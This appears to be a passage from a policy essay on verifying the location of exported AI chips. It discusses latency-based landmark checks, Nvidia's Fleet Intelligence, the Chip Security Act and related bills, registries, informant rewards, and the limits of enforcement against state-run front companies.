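*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of technical methods, mentions a proposal to keep a worldwide chip registry on a blockchain. The blockchain would make it hard to secretly alter an old entry, but it would not stop an owner from making a false one. If two companies agree on the same lie, their reports will match. A registry therefore needs a second source for where the chips are.

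### How signal delay limits a chip's distance

Nothing travels faster than light, so the time a chip takes to answer a message limits how far away it can be. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a message.
2. The chip sends back a reply that proves its identity with a cryptographic key unique to that chip.
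3. The server measures the time between the two. Half of that time, multiplied by the speed of the signal, is the greatest distance at which the chip can be.

Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, or about 200 in optical fibre. Suppose that a buyer has declared a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and that a chip answers a landmark in Singapore within 4 milliseconds. Using the higher speed to be safe, its distance from Singapore is at most

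½ × 4 ms × 300 km/ms = 600 km.

Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least

2 × 2,600 km / 300 km/ms ≈ 17 ms.

The chip therefore can't be in Hong Kong or anywhere else in China. The result doesn't prove it is in Johor, since much of Malaysia and part of Indonesia also lie within 600 kilometres.

A slow reply proves much less than a fast one. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), which tested distance limits on rented chips, calls the round-trip time "one-sided evidence", because whoever runs the machine can add delay but can't make the signal faster. A reply after 40 milliseconds might come from Hong Kong, or from a Johor data centre with a poor connection. A regulator should therefore make the owner show that the chip is near a landmark, and treat persistently slow replies as a reason to visit.

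Using several landmarks narrows the area because the chip must lie within every landmark's limit. In the tests on rented chips, the limit was 79 kilometres for a chip in a region with many landmarks and 298 kilometres for one whose nearest usable landmark was farther away. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). In fibre, a delay of a third of a millisecond accounts for that distance. That accuracy is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not neighbouring data centres from each other. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) recommends supplementary checks for sites close to the border of a country under export controls.

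#### Cost, and chips that do not answer

The landmarks are cheap. The original study, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by Brass and Aarne, considered delay measurements the most promising method. They estimated that several dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. Spread over 100,000 chips, this comes to

$1,000,000 / 100,000 = $10 per chip,

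compared with an import price of about $34,000 for one of Megaspeed's. Good accuracy around the world would take more landmarks, though fewer than 500, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. Neither number includes the inspectors who would have to follow up the results, and they would probably cost far more than the servers.

The chips already have the hardware to communicate with a landmark. Petrie, a former Intel firmware engineer whom AI Frontiers interviewed, thinks the necessary firmware update would take little work. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration on H100 chips. Scher and Thiergart, however, doubt that the H100's protection against reinstalling older firmware is strong enough.

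A demonstration with a willing owner doesn't show how the method would perform against a hostile one. Voltgrid News cites a Tech Times report that an opponent with enough money and skill could fake a chip's location. A simpler problem is that a chip doesn't reply if someone has switched it off, disconnected it or left it in its box. If 3 per cent of a buyer's 1,000 chips are under repair at any time, 30 missing replies are normal, and nobody should draw conclusions from them. But if none of the 1,000 chips replies for two months after delivery, the buyer should have to show them to an inspector.

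Location verification used this way could have sent an inspector to Company-1's warehouse much sooner. The replicas had no chips to respond, and the real servers, if they responded at all, would have been too far from any landmark in Southeast Asia to pass the check.

### What Fleet Intelligence can report

Nvidia introduced a monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025. The Decoder described its location feature at the time as optional and said it measures network delay and doesn't use GPS. On 30 November 2026, three days before its chief executive testified in the Senate, Nvidia announced that it would make the service mandatory for non-US "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips.

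The operator installs a small program on each server. According to NVIDIA, the program sends readings on the machine's condition to a cloud service, which also checks cryptographically that the chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the program only reads data and that its code is public. It runs on Hopper chips, including the H100 and H200, but the cryptographic check covers only the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. All the chips Hao Global bought were H100s and H200s, so the operator of such machines could more easily falsify the readings.

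Nvidia says the service covers more than 100,000 chips, a number no outsider has checked. Megaspeed alone imported at least 136,000. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia has not published a start date, a list of chip models or the total number of chips in use, or explained what will happen to an operator that refuses. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* also reports that the announcement lists no penalties.

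The requirement has two larger gaps. It applies to neoclouds, so it might not cover a pass-through buyer that claims to be an ordinary company ordering for its own offices. The service also reports only on machines that are running, so it would not have revealed the many chips that Megaspeed left in boxes for weeks or months. Nvidia could close the second gap by comparing the serial numbers of the chips it has sold with those the service has reported, and sending someone to look for the rest.

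Fleet Intelligence locates the machine, but the tenant using it may be in another country. An operator could pass every location check while renting all its chips to a forbidden project.

### The Chip Security Act and two related bills

Members of the House introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). Negotiators then considered it for the annual defence bill. Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent they needed, approved it on 3 December, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. People familiar with the talks told her the text had changed very little. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, which Congress has done every year for half a century.

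Under Huizenga's June text, Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every exported AI data-centre chip. It could accept any of four kinds:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- regular statements by a US-headquartered company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that it can account for all the chips, provided that a US company also certifies continuous control over their operation, repair and disposal;
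- location verification through a trusted landmark server;
- another method that shows "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip to a destination of concern.

Commerce could ask for different mechanisms by region and company. The large American cloud providers would probably choose the statements, since they run their own data centres abroad. A new neocloud in Malaysia might have to accept landmark checks. Commerce could also require companies to report chips that fail a check, after a reasonable time for repairs.

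If the president signed this text at the end of December 2026, Commerce would have to report to Congress by late July 2027, propose regulations by late September and issue a final rule by the end of that year. It would have until the end of 2028 to assess stronger mechanisms and could take two more years to require them. Rehman thinks these deadlines allow far too much time. But they are upper limits, and Nvidia's own requirement suggests that the industry could start sooner.

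The text covers only whether a chip has gone to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo or one that Commerce adds. It also exempts every chip inside the United States. It would therefore not cover a forbidden project in Ohio, and a forbidden project in Thailand could pass its main test if the chips stayed there.

The AI OVERWATCH Act is part of the same package. Kasanmascheff (2026) reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that the act, as introduced, would have given Congress 30 days to block certain export licences. Later drafts were stricter, but accounts of them differ. Eastland describes a ban of at least 18 months on selling Blackwell-class chips to China, while Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe a permanent ban on selling China the most advanced chips. Both report that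 the act would also restrict remote access, which could give BIS's November rule the firmer legal basis it may need. The separate Remote Access Security Act, which has passed only the House, would let Commerce require licences for remote access that could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Nvidia now says it supports giving the November rule statutory backing.

### Power bills and paid informants

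A government can check whether imported chips are running at a large data centre by comparing the site's reported electricity use with its chip imports. Malaysia planned such disclosure in November 2026. A site that has imported 1,000 eight-chip servers needs about 10 megawatts to run them all. If its meter shows 4 megawatts, at least 600 servers' worth of equipment is idle, still in boxes or somewhere else. A new site may have a good explanation, such as a delayed grid connection, which the electricity company can confirm.

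Customs data can also help a government choose which companies to ask. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites work by Ramli that uses existing customs codes to track semiconductor flows and identify countries that restricted goods pass through. These methods detect unusual totals, so they would miss a project that imported only a dozen servers.

Informants can report what meters and customs entries don't record, including what a project is for. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which passed the Senate in May 2026 and went to the House, would pay them. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that anyone whose original information led to a successful enforcement action could receive 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected. If the whole $140 million that Cadence agreed to pay had counted as fines, an informant's share would have been $14 million to $42 million.

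The bill would give BIS 120 days to open a secure reporting platform. A credible report would have to lead to a formal investigation within 60 days, and the informant would get an update every 30 days. Employers could not dismiss or harass employees for a lawful report. These protections should help an engineer at an American server maker but may do little for a warehouse worker in Malaysia, whose employer has no reason to fear an American labour complaint.

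Linking the reward to fines also gives people little incentive to expose empty front companies, which are the cases where investigators most need help. Hao Global had almost no assets of its own, and somebody who exposed a company like that might receive nothing, even if entitled to 30 per cent of the fine. Congress could correct this by guaranteeing a minimum award from the bill's proposed fund, which fines from other cases would finance.

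### Should sellers watch their customers' customers?

Jensen Huang's explanation that the smuggling happens several sales away from Nvidia is also the industry's best argument against a wider duty. A seller has no contract with those buyers, and a distributor may refuse to reveal its customers to a company that could start selling to them directly. The checks also delay legitimate orders. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois server company with a hub in Malaysia, as saying that customers who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". He was still willing to install Fleet Intelligence if it helped them get approval.

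The opposing argument is that nobody else has the maker's information. Nvidia knows the serial numbers, can see which machines report a fault and can refuse to sell more. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* proposes giving companies the main responsibility for location checks and letting them choose the method. Senator Scott asked at the December hearing whether companies could handle such technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Nvidia long denied that smuggling existed, so he has grounds for the question.

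A reasonable division of responsibility is for each company to check its own customer and require by contract that the customer do the same and report the next owner. Sending the names to the registry instead of to the competitor up the chain would answer the distributor's objection. The maker would then have to compare serial numbers and follow up on machines that don't report, but would not have to investigate a buyer four sales away.

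### Security risks and rival suppliers

Nvidia argued in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could use them too, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). A kill switch lets someone disable a chip remotely. Location verification doesn't need one, because the chip only has to answer a message. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches and backdoors.

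That claim goes further than Huizenga's text. Under its wording, nothing in the section directs Commerce to require a kill switch, or a mechanism that disables the chip outside a permitted area, or anything that meaningfully undermines the chip's cybersecurity. But the text doesn't expressly prohibit Commerce from requiring them. A sentence saying that Commerce "may not require" them would settle the matter.

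Some risk remains even without a kill switch. Attackers can study any program that runs on every server and communicates with the outside, though the risk is lower if the program is open source and only sends data. A database with the location of most AI chips would also be valuable to thieves and foreign governments. That risk depends on who keeps the database and how much detail it holds. For most purposes, a regulator needs to know only that a chip is within 100 kilometres of its declared site.

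In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Congressman Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could track the chips. Nothing was in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Nvidia's announcement two weeks later makes the claim of infeasibility hard to defend, though a tool for cooperative customers is easier to build than one that resists tampering.

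The industry worries that foreign buyers will prefer chips that do not report to an American company. The worry has some basis, since China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged backdoors in a chip made for the Chinese market. Huizenga's text would have Commerce assess foreign competition every year and let it waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American companies, provided it sent Congress a detailed quantitative justification 30 days beforehand. For now, the cost of adapting software to other chips should keep most buyers outside China from switching. The industry's case will be much stronger if comparable chips become available elsewhere.

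### Enforcing another country's rules

Singapore does not enforce American export controls, and a small trading state has good reasons not to. If it enforced one power's unilateral rules, another could demand the same, and its courts would have to punish conduct its parliament never prohibited. Rudometkin also fears the new American rules could end up "vilifying an entire region" because of a few bad companies.

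The US argues that it needs local officials in Singapore and Malaysia because the goods leave its jurisdiction there. Those officials hold the customs entries and company records, and one visiting officer can't replace them. Both countries also stand to lose if BIS continues to require licences for every advanced chip they import.

Singapore and Malaysia can protect their own interests without adopting American law. Singapore investigated Megaspeed's suppliers over false declarations, which are an offence there whatever the goods are. Malaysia went further in July 2025 and began requiring its own permit for the export, transshipment or transit of advanced American AI chips. Enforcing that rule protects the accuracy of Malaysian trade records. The United States would have to share evidence, and Singapore complained that it got little when it asked.

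### New names after a listing

Supporters of the Entity List value its speed, since banks and honest suppliers usually stop dealing with a listed company at once. Critics reply that the owner can trade under another name, as Li Fangwei allegedly did for years.

Listing can also be slow. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, and Commerce listed the company 17 months later. Lau and colleagues, citing The New York Times, report that Commerce agents investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted the department, and the case then moved to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. The newspaper also found that the department had approved about two dozen Chinese companies, some with ties to blacklisted firms, to buy or assemble servers with H200 chips. The list is of limited use if the department doesn't check applicants' connections against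 it.

Listing would work better with a registry. A company can change its name in a day without changing the serial numbers on its machines. If Commerce listed the machines as well as the company, a manufacturer could refuse to repair or update them for any later owner. The network could still buy new chips through a new front.

### The smallest set that covers all four purchases

A covert agent project may buy chips, rent computing, order data and hire people. Four measures would cover these purchases with little overlap:

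1. **Chips:** a registry in which both sides report every resale, together with location checks. An inspector visits at short notice when a group of chips goes silent, and tests machines of the inspector's own choice.
2. **Rented computing:** identity checks by the provider on every tenant above a set amount of computing, including who controls the tenant and who pays. The provider keeps its allocation records for several years.
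3. **Data:** a signed statement with every large order for agent training environments, naming the organisation that will train on them and forbidding resale without notice.
4. **People:** a protected channel with guaranteed minimum rewards, open to engineers, data workers and recruiters as well as employees of chip sellers.

The first measure would be the most expensive, mainly because of the inspectors. The second uses information that providers already have. The third would be new, and its threshold should be high, because vendors would reasonably object if it applied to every university that ordered a few test tasks. Power and import disclosure would be the first measure to add to these, because it could reveal large sites whose chips never entered the registry.

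Under a ban on agents, all four measures would have to apply inside the manufacturer's own country, where the Chip Security Act's requirements don't apply. They would still miss some small projects. A group with 100 older chips, bought before the registry began, could stay below every threshold. Only its data suppliers or staff would be likely to reveal it, so the fourth measure shouldn't depend on whether a fine can be collected.

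### When a government runs the front

Most of these checks depend on honest local authorities. If a government is running the project, it also controls the company register, the customs entries and the electricity records, and it decides whether inspectors may enter. It can give a front company a genuine licence, a real address and a history. It can also threaten potential informants.

Records outside the country then become the main evidence. The chip maker has records of what it sold, neighbouring states have their own trade statistics, and landmark servers across the border can still measure delays in the chips' replies. A government could block these messages, but then all the chips in its territory would stop replying at the same time, and other states would notice. Engineers who leave the country can talk, as people in Khan's network did. A state that makes its own advanced chips removes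 much of this evidence, because no foreign manufacturer has the serial numbers.

Location checks would be particularly weak against a government that uses declared chips for forbidden work. A check accurate to 20 miles could not have distinguished Iraq's secret nuclear buildings from the declared ones next door, and even a perfectly accurate check could not show what the chips were computing. Other governments would need an agreement that let inspectors examine the chips' work, and would have to decide in advance what to do if the host government refused.
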